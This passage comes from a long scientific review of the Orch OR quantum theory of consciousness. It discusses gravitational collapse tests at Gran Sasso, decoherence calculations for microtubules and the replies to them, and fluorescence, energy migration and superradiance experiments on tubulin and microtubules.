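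Hameroff and Penrose also revised their account of the timing. If each collapse is one conscious moment and collapses happen at random with an average gap of 25 milliseconds, about one gap in seven will be longer than 50 milliseconds. They admit that such irregular collapses can't easily produce a steady 40-hertz brain rhythm. Their alternative uses beats, the slow pulsing one hears when two musical notes are almost in tune. A quantum state of energy E oscillates at the frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant, so two states with energies E₁ and E₂ in superposition produce a beat at |E₁ − E₂|/h. For example, states oscillating at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz produce a 40-hertz beat. In this scheme, the collapse leaves behind an ordinary, non-quantum oscillation at the beat frequency rather than selecting one of two positions.

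The superposition can then collapse after a tiny fraction of a millisecond, which makes decoherence less of a threat. But a shorter τ means a larger E_G, which requires more tubulins. For a τ of 10^-8 seconds, Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a billion neurons would be needed, or one percent of the brain. Scaling up their 25-millisecond figure gives 5 × 10^16 tubulins, so each of those neurons would have to contribute about 5 percent of its tubulins instead of 0.1 percent. Hameroff and Penrose also compare the beating microtubules to violinists playing the same note out of step. It isn't clear how out-of-step oscillations would produce the synchronized rhythm that the scheme is meant to explain.

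### The underground test at Gran Sasso

The obvious way to test the formula is to put an object into superposition and see whether it collapses in the predicted time. Penrose and several colleagues proposed doing this with a mirror of about 10^-12 kilograms, which should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. Experimenters can't yet keep anything that heavy in superposition for long enough. By 2021, the heaviest molecules they had put into a superposition of positions were about a quarter as heavy as one tubulin pair.

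In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for a side effect of collapse instead. They assumed that collapses happen at random, as radioactive decays do. Together with the formula for τ, this assumption leads to an equation that Diósi had published in the 1980s, which implies that all particles constantly receive tiny random kicks, whether or not anyone has prepared a superposition. Charged particles give off radiation when accelerated, so ordinary matter should constantly emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

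The amount of radiation emitted depends on R₀, the width over which each particle's mass is spread. This width also affects the tubulin count. The formula for E_G needs a nonzero width because the self-energy of a pointlike particle is infinite. A smaller R₀ means harder kicks, and the predicted radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³. It is also proportional to the square of the number of protons in the nucleus, because they emit together. For germanium, that is a factor of 32² = 1,024.

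The team used a germanium crystal, 8 centimeters wide and long, that both emits and detects radiation. They surrounded it with copper and lead in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where 1,400 meters of rock block nearly all cosmic rays. Over 62 days in 2014 and 2015, the detector recorded 576 events with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. A simulation of the leftover radioactivity in the apparatus predicted 506.

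From these counts, Donadi and colleagues concluded with 95 percent probability that R₀ is larger than 5.4 × 10^-11 meters. By their formula, an R₀ exactly at this limit would produce about 115 events, so the limit holds even if collapse caused all 70 extra events. Penrose had suggested that R₀ is the quantum spread of the nucleus, which is about 5 × 10^-12 meters in this crystal. That value would have produced over 140,000 events.

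Other detectors have since raised the limit. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, set a limit of about 8.7 × 10^-11 meters, after a correction and a conversion to the same convention. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, has raised it to 4.5 × 10^-10 meters, about eight times the Gran Sasso limit.

Donadi and colleagues originally concluded that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out". Three members of that team, including Diósi, now draw a narrower conclusion. According to Curceanu and colleagues, the experiment excluded only the combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's value for R₀. Diósi's equation remains viable if R₀ is above the new limit, as do versions in which the kicks lack the high frequencies that produce energetic radiation, although other experiments constrain those versions. The formula τ ≈ ħ/E_G "was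 not tested at all", because it does not by itself imply any radiation.

The narrower conclusion seems right. The original depended on assuming that collapse works like radioactive decay, which Donadi and colleagues had themselves called only the simplest option.

### What the test means for Orch OR

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports their results for a 25-millisecond conscious moment. At the nuclear separation Hameroff and Penrose assume, about 10^23 tubulins would have to be in superposition, but the brain has only about 10^20. The philosopher of physics Kelvin McQueen puts the required number more exactly at 4 × 10^23.

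This number is so large because the Gran Sasso limit on R₀, the size of the blur, is about 20,000 times larger than the 2.5 femtometers in the original calculation. E_G falls with the cube of R₀, so each tubulin contributes about 10^13 times less, and the number of tubulins required rises from 2 × 10^10 to 2 × 10^23. By the same scaling, the XENONnT limit would multiply this new requirement by nearly 600.

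Derakhshani and colleagues also considered a superposition in which the two copies of a tubulin are about 3 nanometers apart, roughly the size of the protein. This needs only about 10^12 tubulins, and the brain has more than enough. But entire proteins would have to stay in superposition at that separation for 25 milliseconds, far beyond anything physicists have achieved in a laboratory. This version would also bring back the kind of large movement that Hameroff and Penrose had abandoned.

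McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, agrees that this variant of Orch OR has been refuted, but says that nobody ever advocated it. He says Diósi and Penrose agree only on the average lifetime of a superposition. In Diósi's model, collapse is gradual and disturbs the particles. For Penrose, collapse is instantaneous and retroactive, so after it happens, the particle has always been in roughly the selected place. The particle never jumps, so it does not radiate.

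Penrose has not worked this idea out mathematically, which Derakhshani and colleagues count as a weakness of Orch OR. McQueen thinks Penrose could reply that the models with exact equations are the ones that predict unobserved radiation and conflict with relativity, so it may be reasonable to wait for better concepts. That is a fair defense of continuing to work on the idea, but the radiation experiments cannot currently test Penrose's version because it predicts nothing they could detect.

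Retroactive collapse also doesn't solve the problem with the number of tubulins, which comes from the blur of the nuclei, whether or not anything radiates. If the nuclei in tubulin are spread over 5 × 10^-12 meters, like those in the germanium crystal, then by Penrose's own rule for R₀ a 25-millisecond moment would require more than 10^20 tubulins, about as many as the brain contains. This estimate is rough, and a protein at body temperature differs from a cold crystal. Still, a defender of Orch OR would have to show either that the nuclei in tubulin have much sharper positions or that the two copies are much farther apart than 2.5 femtometers.

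Other versions remain possible. McQueen mentions Orch OR variants based on different collapse models, and a modification by Diósi in which collapse conserves energy. Derakhshani and colleagues planned to recalculate the tubulin numbers with more realistic models of this kind.

### Related proposals without gravity

Several researchers keep parts of Orch OR but leave out gravitational collapse, which is the part that needs new physics.

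Wiest's general hypothesis of a collective quantum state would lose the least if gravity-related collapse were wrong. Wiest favors Orch OR, but some of his main arguments don't depend on how that state ends. One is that entanglement would explain the unity of experience, as Hameroff and Penrose also think. He also uses the hypothesis to explain why anesthetics act so selectively even though they bind to many proteins. On his account, weak binding is enough to disturb a delicately organized quantum state, and other proteins have no such organization to disturb. The hypothesis requires no new law of physics, but it does require a large entangled state that survives in living tissue, so it faces the same decoherence problem as Orch OR.

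Travis Craddock, the physicist Jack Tuszynski and their colleagues have studied a smaller-scale process, the transfer of energy between ring-shaped amino acids in tubulin. Tubulin contains 32 of these amino acids, most within one or two nanometers of another. When one ring absorbs energy, it may pass the energy to the next without giving up an electron, much as pigments do in photosynthesis. Chains of rings could form quantum energy channels through the microtubule, and anesthetics might bind in the same places and interfere with them. This proposal keeps Orch OR's location for the quantum effects and its explanation of anesthesia, and it needs only standard quantum chemistry. But energy transfer between neighboring rings falls far short of a state that unites thousands of neurons. Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon (2022), in *Radical pairs may play a role in microtubule reorganization*, also caution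 that the evidence for electronic coherence beyond extremely short times is weak.

The physicists Nick Mavromatos and Dimitri Nanopoulos treat the microtubule as an electromagnetic cavity, which confines waves much as two facing mirrors confine light. In their model, ordered water inside the tube allows the trapped waves to couple strongly to the electric dipoles of tubulin, and energy can then travel along the tube with little loss. They keep Orch OR's coherent dipoles, but in their model ordinary contact with the surroundings ends the coherence, so the cavity needs no new physics. Their work in the 1990s did need new physics, because it attributed collapse in microtubules to effects from string theory, which no experiment has confirmed.

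Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon's own proposal departs furthest from Orch OR. It involves radicals, which are molecules with an odd number of electrons, which leaves one unpaired. When two radicals form together, the spins of their unpaired electrons can be in a superposition of two joint states, the singlet and the triplet, which lead to different chemical products. Even a weak magnetic field can change how often each product forms. This effect is the best-established explanation of how migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. The superposition involves only two molecules, and in this model the pair lasts about a microsecond.

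Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon wanted to explain an experiment in which about 95 percent of tubulin assembled into microtubules in the Earth's magnetic field, but only about 64 percent did so when the experimenters shielded it from the field. They suggest that tryptophan in tubulin forms radical pairs with superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. In their model, removing the field lowers the proportion of triplet products from around 60 percent to around 40 percent. They assume that the assembly rate of microtubules falls in the same proportion, from 90 to 60 per second, while the disassembly rate stays at 150. The assembled share of tubulin is the assembly rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so it drops from 37.5 to 28.6 percent, or by a factor of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 in the experiment.

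The model reproduces the direction and rough size of the change, but not the actual amounts of assembled tubulin. Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon chose the rates to fit the experiment and assumed the link between radical pairs and assembly. They do make a prediction that chemists could check. Zinc affects how stable microtubules are, and zinc-67 is its only stable isotope with a nuclear spin, so if radical pairs are involved, zinc-67 should lead to more assembled microtubules than the other isotopes do. They present this work as linking radical pairs to microtubule theories of consciousness, although the model only concerns how microtubules assemble.

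## Calculations of how long quantum states could last in a neuron

Orch OR needs a superposition of many tubulins to survive inside a living neuron until gravity collapses it, which takes 25 milliseconds in the original version. Nobody has measured how long such a state would last, so the theory's supporters and critics both rely on calculations. Their estimates range from 10⁻¹³ seconds to 0.1 seconds. The largest part of the difference comes from one assumption about distance.

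### How ions and water end a superposition

Decoherence can be much faster than friction, so an object can move almost freely through a liquid and still lose its quantum behavior at once. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimeter apart. The first water molecule that bounces off the grain carries away a record of the grain's position, which ends the superposition, but it barely slows the grain, which is far heavier. Tegmark suspects that claims about well-isolated quantum states in the brain have sometimes confused decoherence with friction.

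A collision can distinguish between two positions if they are farther apart than the colliding particle's quantum wavelength. For a water molecule or a sodium ion at body temperature, this wavelength is about 0.03 nanometers, less than the width of an atom. Warmth keeps the water liquid and the particles moving, so the collisions continue.

Ions can also do this from a distance. If a charge in a microtubule is in two places at once, a nearby ion feels a slightly different force from each, and the difference gradually changes the ion's momentum. Once the change is about as large as the ion's ordinary thermal momentum, √(mkT), the ion's motion reveals where the charge is. This leads to Tegmark's formula for the coherence time:

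τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here, a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. N is the number of elementary charges in superposition, q is the size of one such charge, g is the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, and s is the separation between the two positions. Doubling the charge in superposition or the separation halves the coherence time, while doubling the distance to the ion makes it eight times as long.

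### Tegmark's estimate

Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then be both inside and outside the cell membrane, and collisions would end the superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. Orch OR does not require such superpositions, although people often cite this figure in arguments about the theory.

For microtubules, Tegmark used a model in which the dipoles of neighboring tubulins line up, and a "kink", where their direction reverses, travels along the tube. Calcium ions attached to the tubulin give the kink a charge of about 1,000 elementary charges. He assumed that the kink was in two places at once, at least 24 nanometers (one microtubule diameter) apart, and that the nearest free ion was 26 nanometers away. He calculated that this superposition would last about 10^-13 seconds. The kink needs about 5 × 10^-7 seconds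 to travel along a short microtubule, so the superposition would end millions of times sooner.

Some of his choices favored the quantum theories. He included only one ion, although about a thousand others are nearly as close. He also ignored collisions with water next to the microtubule, because some theorists argue that this water is orderly enough to belong to the quantum state. Mavromatos and Nanopoulos had obtained a lifetime of 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds for a similar kink. An earlier estimate of one second, based on their string-theory approach, treated quantum gravity as the main disturbance and left out the ions.

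Tegmark left out screening, which might be expected to protect the kink. In screening, ions of opposite charge in the cell's salty fluid gather around any exposed charge and cancel its field within about a nanometer. He left it out because the nearest ions do the screening and also cause most of the decoherence. This seems right, since the position of an ion that has moved to cancel a charge depends on where that charge is.

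Tegmark concluded that a simulated brain does not need quantum coherence. At most, it needs a source of random numbers to reproduce the unpredictability of quantum events.

### The reply from supporters of Orch OR

Two years later, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, objected that nobody had proposed a kink in two places at once. Orch OR put each tubulin into a superposition of two shapes. They adapted Tegmark's formula to this picture and obtained 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. Four inputs changed:

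| Input | Tegmark's estimate | The reply | Effect on coherence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of the two positions | 24 nanometers | a few femtometers | about 10 million times longer |
| Source of the electric force | about 1,000 charges | tubulin's dipole | about 1,000 times longer |
| Distance to the nearest ion | 26 nanometers | 14 nanometers | about 10 times shorter |
| Weakening of the force by water | none | a factor of 10 | 10 times longer |

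The dipole matters because its positive and negative ends partly cancel, so its force is weaker and falls off faster with distance. Hagan and colleagues also pointed out that Tegmark counted the calcium ions but ignored the many negative charges on tubulin. They measured the distance to the ion from the middle of the tube, which brings the ion closer and weakens their own case. The factor of 10 for water is a cautious estimate, since water can weaken electric forces by a factor of up to 80.

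Together, the changes in the table lengthen the calculated time by a factor of about 10^10, somewhat more than the published figures imply, but none of these numbers is precise. The three changes other than the smaller separation lengthen it only about a thousandfold, to around 10^-10 seconds. Rosa and Faber also got 10^-10 seconds in *Quantum Models of Mind*, using the dipole formula with Tegmark's distances.

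Even 10^-4 seconds is 250 times shorter than a 25-millisecond conscious moment, and 10^-5 seconds is 2,500 times shorter. Either would be long enough for the 2014 version of Orch OR, which might need only 10^-7 seconds.

Hagan and colleagues also argued that the formula must be wrong because it gives shorter coherence times at lower temperatures. Quantum states generally last longer in the cold, which is why many quantum devices need refrigeration. Rosa and Faber found that the formula holds only while the ion's quantum blur is much smaller than its distance from the microtubule. Close to absolute zero, the blur becomes very large and a different formula applies, under which cooling lengthens the coherence time. At body temperature, the blur is about 0.01 nanometers, more than a thousand times smaller than the distance, so the objection doesn't affect the estimate for a brain.

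Another objection is that Tegmark's formula treats the ion and the microtubule state as stationary while the superposition decays. That is reasonable over his 10^-13 seconds, but over the reply's 10^-4 seconds ions constantly drift past, and each can carry away information about the state. Hagan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails at their longer times, so the formula cannot support their figure.

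### Is the smaller separation justified?

The separation of a few femtometers comes from Orch OR's own calculation of gravitational collapse. Hameroff and Penrose based that calculation on the shift of atomic nuclei because it gives the fastest collapse. No measurement of tubulin supports the number. Tegmark's 24 nanometers doesn't come from Orch OR, so it was reasonable to object to it, but replacing it with the theory's preferred value does not provide independent evidence.

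The separation used in the reply also poses a physical problem, because gravitational collapse depends on how far mass moves, while ions respond to how far charge moves. In the shape-change version, a tubulin subunit and its charges shift by about a tenth of the subunit's radius, or roughly 0.2 nanometers, which is nearly 100,000 times that separation. In Hameroff and Penrose's later dipole version, the nuclei move by femtometers, but a nearby ion would respond to the electron, which moves by a nanometer. With these larger distances, the same method gives a lifetime of roughly 10^-9 seconds for a quantum state in a single tubulin, even with the generous allowance for water.

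A conscious moment also needs far more than one tubulin. If 2 × 10^10 of them are in a joint superposition of two arrangements, a record of any one reveals the arrangement of all. If each has its own nearby ion, the coherence time falls by at least the square root of their number, a factor of about 140,000. Even the 10^-4 seconds in the reply would then drop below 10^-9 seconds. The shorter coherence time in the 2014 version doesn't avoid this problem, because a faster collapse requires more tubulins, about 10^15 for 10^-7 seconds according to *Quantum theories of consciousness*.

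### Proposed ways to protect the quantum state

Hagan and colleagues thought 10^-4 seconds was too short and suggested several ways to extend it. The main one involves actin, another protein in the cell's scaffolding. In Orch OR, an actin gel surrounds the microtubules during the isolated phase of each cycle and then turns liquid. This alternation is also the theory's answer to Tegmark's more general argument that any protected quantum state would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons.

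Water molecules are more orderly close to a protein surface than farther away, and most of the water in a bundle of microtubules packed in actin gel would be close to a surface. Hagan and colleagues suggest that this ordering could keep disturbances hundreds of nanometers away. They estimate that a tenfold increase in distance would raise the coherence time to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds, roughly what a 25-millisecond conscious moment would require.

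For this to work, though, the gel has to keep out ions as well as order the water. Ions in a cell are typically about 2 nanometers apart, so a region 100 nanometers across would normally contain tens of thousands of them. Hagan and colleagues cite evidence that actin gels form quickly at synapses and that cells contain ordered water, but none that the gel is free of ions. The gel and the water are also part of the surroundings, and their molecules, even when ordered, can still move in response to a tubulin's charge and so record its state.

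Another proposal relies on energy from the cell's metabolism. A laser produces coherent light at room temperature because a steady energy supply replaces its losses, and Hagan and colleagues think that GTP, a molecule that supplies energy to microtubules, might do the same for them. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* (2024) also criticizes Tegmark for ignoring the brain's constant energy supply, although the figure it disputes, 10^-20 seconds, is his estimate for firing neurons, not microtubules. However, a laser's energy supply keeps many light waves in step, which is different from preserving a superposition of two distinguishable arrangements. An ordinary laser beam stays coherent while constantly losing and gaining photons, but one stray photon can be enough to destroy such a superposition by revealing which arrangement the system is in.

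The last proposal is error correction, which engineers use to protect information in quantum computers. It spreads the information over many particles, so that an error in a few of them can be found and reversed. Tubulins form spiral paths around the microtubule, and the numbers of paths winding left and right are consecutive Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and so on). Penrose has suggested that this arrangement might be ideal for error correction. Besides a suitable layout, a quantum computer needs a way to check for errors without revealing the stored information, and to fix them faster than new ones appear. Hagan and colleagues do not identify anything in the cell that would do the checking.

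Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they don't rule out quantum states in the brain. In their alternative, some mechanism protects a growing quantum state until it reaches a critical size. Contact with the surroundings then ends the state, which produces the conscious moment. They acknowledge that replacing gravity with decoherence means giving up Penrose's claim that the process is non-computable. Nobody has demonstrated the protective mechanism their alternative requires.

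### Does tubulin have suitable quantum states?

These calculations all assume that tubulin has two states that could form a superposition. A group of Australian chemists and physicists has disputed this assumption since 2009. Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) summarize their two earlier objections and add a third in *Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is not scientifically justified*.

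The first concerns tubulin's change of shape, which Reimers and colleagues found to be an irreversible chemical reaction. A quantum bit could use a vibration, in which a molecule moves back and forth between two arrangements without losing energy. The difference matters because a reaction that releases heat leaves a trace in the surroundings that shows whether the reaction has happened.

The energy needed depends on how often tubulins switch. If each switch uses one GTP molecule, which releases roughly 10^-19 joules, the 10^16 switches per second that Hameroff and Penrose suggest for a neuron would take about a thousandth of a watt. The entire brain would need about 100 million watts, but it runs on about 20. Switching 2 × 10^10 tubulins 40 times a second would take less than a millionth of a watt. So energy rules out very fast changes of shape but not slow ones, while irreversibility is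 a problem for both.

The second objection is about the source of the coherence. Earlier versions of Orch OR relied on Fröhlich condensation, an effect that the physicist Herbert Fröhlich predicted in 1968. *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* explains that if energy flows into a set of vibrating molecules fast enough, the surplus should collect in the vibration with the lowest frequency.

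In 2009 Reimers and colleagues distinguished weak, strong and coherent Fröhlich condensates. In a weak condensate, one vibration has more energy than usual, which could affect chemical reactions. In a strong condensate, a very large share of the energy goes into that one vibration. Orch OR needs the coherent form, in which the energy is also in a single quantum state. The researchers found that a Fröhlich condensate would be extremely incoherent. Even its non-quantum effects would become significant only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin (about 230 °C) while the rest stayed at room temperature. The most plausible kind in a cell is therefore a weak condensate, which would not help Orch OR.

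Reimers and colleagues described the effect as predicted but never observed. Since then, *Cellular effects of terahertz waves* has cited a first observation in a protein, and *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* (2026) says that evidence from several proteins is accumulating. *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes* is more cautious, calling the proposed effects of terahertz radiation on biological matter, apart from heating, "rather unexplored and controversial". Even a confirmed condensate would show only that energy gathers in one vibration, not that a protein can hold a superposition, which the theory needs.

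The third objection is to the 2014 version, which replaced changes of shape with dipoles. Reimers and colleagues complain that it lists several possible quantum bits without properly defining any. One candidate is the electric dipole behind the London force, a weak attraction between molecules. They point out that this dipole is a brief fluctuation in the electron cloud, so it lacks two stable states. Another candidate is nuclear spin, but the theory does not name the nuclei. They add that quantum processes involving the motion of electrons usually stay coherent for between 10 femtoseconds (10^-14 seconds) and 30 picoseconds (3 × 10^-11 seconds). The longest of these times is about 3,000 times too short for a requirement of 10^-7 seconds.

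Hameroff and Penrose responded in 2014 that they had specified the quantum bit as a spiral path of dipoles around the microtubule. The dipoles can point one way, the other way, or both at once. This defines the two states, and a path of many tubulins might resist errors better than a single tubulin. But it doesn't explain how the cell would put the path into a superposition or keep it isolated, both of which Reimers and colleagues had asked for.

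### Photosynthesis and bird navigation

Supporters of quantum theories of consciousness often answer the "warm and wet" objection with examples from biology. The best known is photosynthesis, in which pigments pass energy from absorbed light to the place where the cell uses it. In 2007 Gregory Engel, Graham Fleming and colleagues detected oscillating signals in a bacterial light-harvesting protein cooled to about −196 °C. The signals lasted more than 600 femtoseconds, and many researchers took them as evidence that the energy was in a superposition across several pigments. Later experiments found similar signals at ordinary temperatures.

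Researchers now attribute most of the long-lasting oscillations to molecular vibrations. In 2017 Hong-Guang Duan and colleagues measured the electronic coherence in the same protein at room temperature and found that it lasted only about 60 femtoseconds. They concluded that the energy transfer does not depend on long-lived electronic coherence. Energy can still spread over several neighboring pigments, which is a quantum effect, but photosynthesis is no longer good evidence that cells can protect a delicate superposition for a long time. Even the original 600 femtoseconds would be more than 100,000 times too short for the fastest version of Orch OR discussed above.

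Bird navigation is a better example. If birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of radicals, the spins of two electrons have to stay coherent for about a microsecond at body temperature. That would be long enough for the 2014 version of Orch OR. Spins stay coherent longer because they respond to magnetic fields and are much less sensitive to the electric forces in Tegmark's calculation. This gives Hameroff and Penrose a reason to prefer magnetic dipoles. But with magnetic dipoles there is still almost no displaced mass for gravity to act on, and a pair of radicals involves just two electrons, whereas Orch OR requires coherence across billions of proteins in different neurons.

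### A 2026 model of tryptophan networks

Recent calculations have shifted from whole tubulins to the electrons in tryptophan, one of the protein's ring-shaped amino acids. Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, modeled what happens after one of tubulin's eight tryptophans, or several jointly, absorbs a single ultraviolet photon. The photon's energy can spread through the network in a superposition of locations until the network emits it as light.

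How long coherence lasts depends on how the tryptophans share the energy. In superradiant arrangements, their light waves reinforce each other and the energy escapes quickly. In a single tubulin, most of the coherence was then gone after about a nanosecond. In subradiant arrangements, the waves cancel, and the coherence stayed high throughout an 80-nanosecond simulation. An excitation that started evenly spread but without coherence never developed any.

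Gassab and colleagues then placed the tubulin in a ring of 13, the number that goes once around a microtubule. Coherence within the original tubulin generally decreased, but some information flowed to its neighbors and back. For a stack of 100 rings, with 10,400 tryptophans, the researchers could no longer simulate changes over time, so they calculated how slowly each state would give off light. The slowest states lasted for milliseconds if the structure was perfectly regular. Adding realistic irregularities broke long-range coherence in the superradiant state into fragments. The irregularities disrupted subradiant states less, and these still lasted far longer than superradiant ones.

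These milliseconds describe how long the energy would stay in the network if it could escape only as light, so they are not comparable to the coherence times in Tegmark's calculation. The model leaves out the surrounding water and energy loss as heat, and it represents molecular motion only as fixed irregularities. The omitted processes are the main reasons to expect electronic coherence to disappear quickly. Gassab and colleagues list several of them as next steps for the model.

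It is also unclear how often a neuron would start the process. One ultraviolet photon of this kind carries about 170 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature, so random motion would almost never supply enough energy. Gassab and colleagues suggest that stray light or reactions with reactive oxygen could supply it. They do not claim that neurons compute with these excitations, and think any influence would more likely be indirect, such as affecting how other proteins attach to microtubules.

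## Measurements on microtubules outside the living brain

The calculations of coherence time disagree because they rest on different assumptions about distances, ions and water. Measuring microtubules directly avoids some of these assumptions. Experimenters have mostly used purified microtubules, often made from pig-brain tubulin, in a small glass cell. Such a sample lacks the rest of the neuron and presumably has no experiences, so it can help test whether quantum effects occur in microtubules, but not whether those effects are the basis of consciousness.

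### How fluorescence reveals moving energy

Tryptophan is one of the 20 standard amino acids in proteins. Its double ring absorbs ultraviolet light best at a wavelength of about 280 nanometers, and the absorbed energy lifts an electron into a higher state. A few nanoseconds later the electron drops back, releasing the energy either as heat or as a photon of longer wavelength. This emission of light is called fluorescence. A tubulin pair contains eight tryptophans and about 34 tyrosines, which have a single ring and absorb ultraviolet more weakly.

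An excited ring can instead pass its energy to a nearby molecule that can absorb at the same frequency, because the ring's oscillating electric field drives that molecule's electrons. In the standard theory, named after Theodor Förster, doubling the distance between them makes this transfer 64 times slower. The theory treats each transfer as a separate random hop, so it doesn't involve a superposition spread over many molecules.

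To detect the hops, researchers add a dye that can take energy from tryptophan. The tryptophan then stays excited for a shorter time on average, and the dye begins to glow.

### How far energy travels in a microtubule

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Penrose and Hameroff, used this method on tubulin from pig brains. They mixed ordinary tubulin with tubulin that carried one or two dye molecules per pair, assembled the mixture into microtubules, and varied the share of dyed tubulin. They excited the tryptophans with flashes of 305-nanometer light, which tyrosine does not absorb, and timed the emitted photons.

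More dye shortened the tryptophan lifetime, as expected. The effect was about three times stronger in microtubules than in separate tubulins, because energy in a microtubule can also hop to dyes on neighboring tubulins. The team used these results to calculate a diffusion length, roughly how far the energy travels before the tryptophans lose it. It was 6.6 nanometers in microtubules and 4 nanometers in separate tubulins. A simulation of Förster hopping between the rings of a microtubule gave only 1.5 nanometers. Kalra and colleagues cite 20 to 80 nanometers for chlorophyll, which is specialized for energy transfer.

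The energy travels farther than expected for a structural protein, but less than the 8-nanometer length of one tubulin pair. It can cross into the next pair if it starts near the edge of its own. Orch OR requires a single quantum state across about 20 billion tubulins for a 25-millisecond conscious moment.

The review *Quantum theories of consciousness* treats the gap between 1.5 and 6.6 nanometers as a sign that the energy moves coherently, in a superposition of locations. Kalra and colleagues offer several explanations, not all of which require coherence. One is that Förster's formula treats each ring as a point, which fails when rings are very close together. The team examined five close pairs of tyrosines and found that their electron clouds overlap enough to strengthen the coupling, which could make the hops faster without coherence.

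The size of the gap is uncertain too. The team calls its figure a reliable order of magnitude, not a definite value. The calculation assumes that a dye captures energy only from within 1 nanometer. Förster transfer often works over several nanometers, and if the dyes captured energy from farther away, the true diffusion length would be shorter. That might also help explain why even separate tubulins, outside a microtubule, gave 4 nanometers.

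The experiment also does not show how the energy spread. In a random walk, the typical distance grows with the square root of time, whereas a coherent wave at first spreads in proportion to time. The team measured how strongly the dyes drained energy from the tryptophans and used random-walk equations to convert this into a distance, so the distance they calculated assumes a random walk.

### Is the lifetime a coherence time?

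For a random walk on a surface, the diffusion length is L = √(4Dτ), where D is the diffusion coefficient and τ is the lifetime of the excitation. Kalra and colleagues give D as 3.15 × 10^-5 square centimeters per second, which implies a lifetime of about 3.5 nanoseconds. Roeloffs and Tuszynski (2026), in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, describe the same experiment as showing quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds. Tuszynski was an author of both papers.

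But this lifetime is only the time the energy stays in the protein. A superposition of locations can decohere much sooner, leaving the energy on one ring or another. In the photosynthetic protein discussed earlier, electronic coherence disappeared after about 60 femtoseconds, while energy transfer continued. Even if coherence lasted the full 5 nanoseconds, that would be 20 times too short for the 10^-7-second version of Orch OR and 5 million times too short for the 25-millisecond one.

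Kalra and colleagues themselves think it unlikely that living things make any use of tubulin's ability to transport light energy.

### What the anesthetics did

The team then added anesthetics, each at 50 micromolar. Etomidate reduced the diffusion length by about 16 percent, to 5.6 nanometers, and isoflurane reduced it by about 13 percent, to 5.8 nanometers. If energy transfer counts as a quantum optical effect, Orch OR survived the test Hameroff set for it.

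The test was not very demanding, because the effect does not seem specific to anesthetics. Picrotoxin, which causes convulsions, also weakened the transfer, although Kalra and colleagues mention this without giving data. In their computer simulations, both anesthetics bound weakly or moderately to 16 sites on tubulin, with no clear preference among them. The team suggests that the drugs alter how much the surrounding material weakens the electric forces between the rings. Many other small molecules that bind to tubulin might do the same.

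The doses are also a problem. The independent researcher Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, calls them "pharmacologically relevant", but the isoflurane dose was far below clinical levels and the etomidate dose far above them. During surgery, the concentration of isoflurane in the body's water is roughly 300 micromolar, about six times what the team used. Etomidate makes people unconscious at around 1 micromolar in the blood, and blood proteins bind most of that, so the test dose was at least 50 times too high. Relative to what a patient needs, the etomidate solution was some 300 times stronger than the isoflurane solution, yet the two had nearly the same effect.

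If damped energy transfer caused unconsciousness, etomidate should have had a far larger effect than isoflurane. The GABA channel mutation that makes mice insensitive to etomidate does not alter their tubulin, so any effect etomidate has on tubulin is apparently not enough to anesthetize them. The evidence on isoflurane is less conclusive. It had an effect at a sixth of the clinical concentration and might have a larger one at the full concentration, but the team reports only one dose.

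The microtubules in this experiment were saturated with paclitaxel, a drug that stabilizes them. Supporters of Orch OR predict that such drugs make animals harder to anesthetize. Both anesthetics still reduced energy transfer here, so if the drugs do have that effect, it can't be because they completely block this reduction.

### Superradiance: a small measured effect and a large modeled one

Superradiant molecules, like those in the tryptophan model of Gassab and colleagues, share one excitation and give off its energy as light faster than a single molecule would. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, looked for this indirectly by measuring quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed photons that a sample gives back as fluorescence. If Γ is the rate of light emission and Γ_nr is the rate of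 all other losses, then

quantum yield = Γ / (Γ + Γ_nr)

Superradiance increases Γ and should therefore increase the yield. Babcock and colleagues found the following yields from tryptophan at two excitation wavelengths:

| Sample | Yield at 280 nm | Yield at 295 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
| Separate tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

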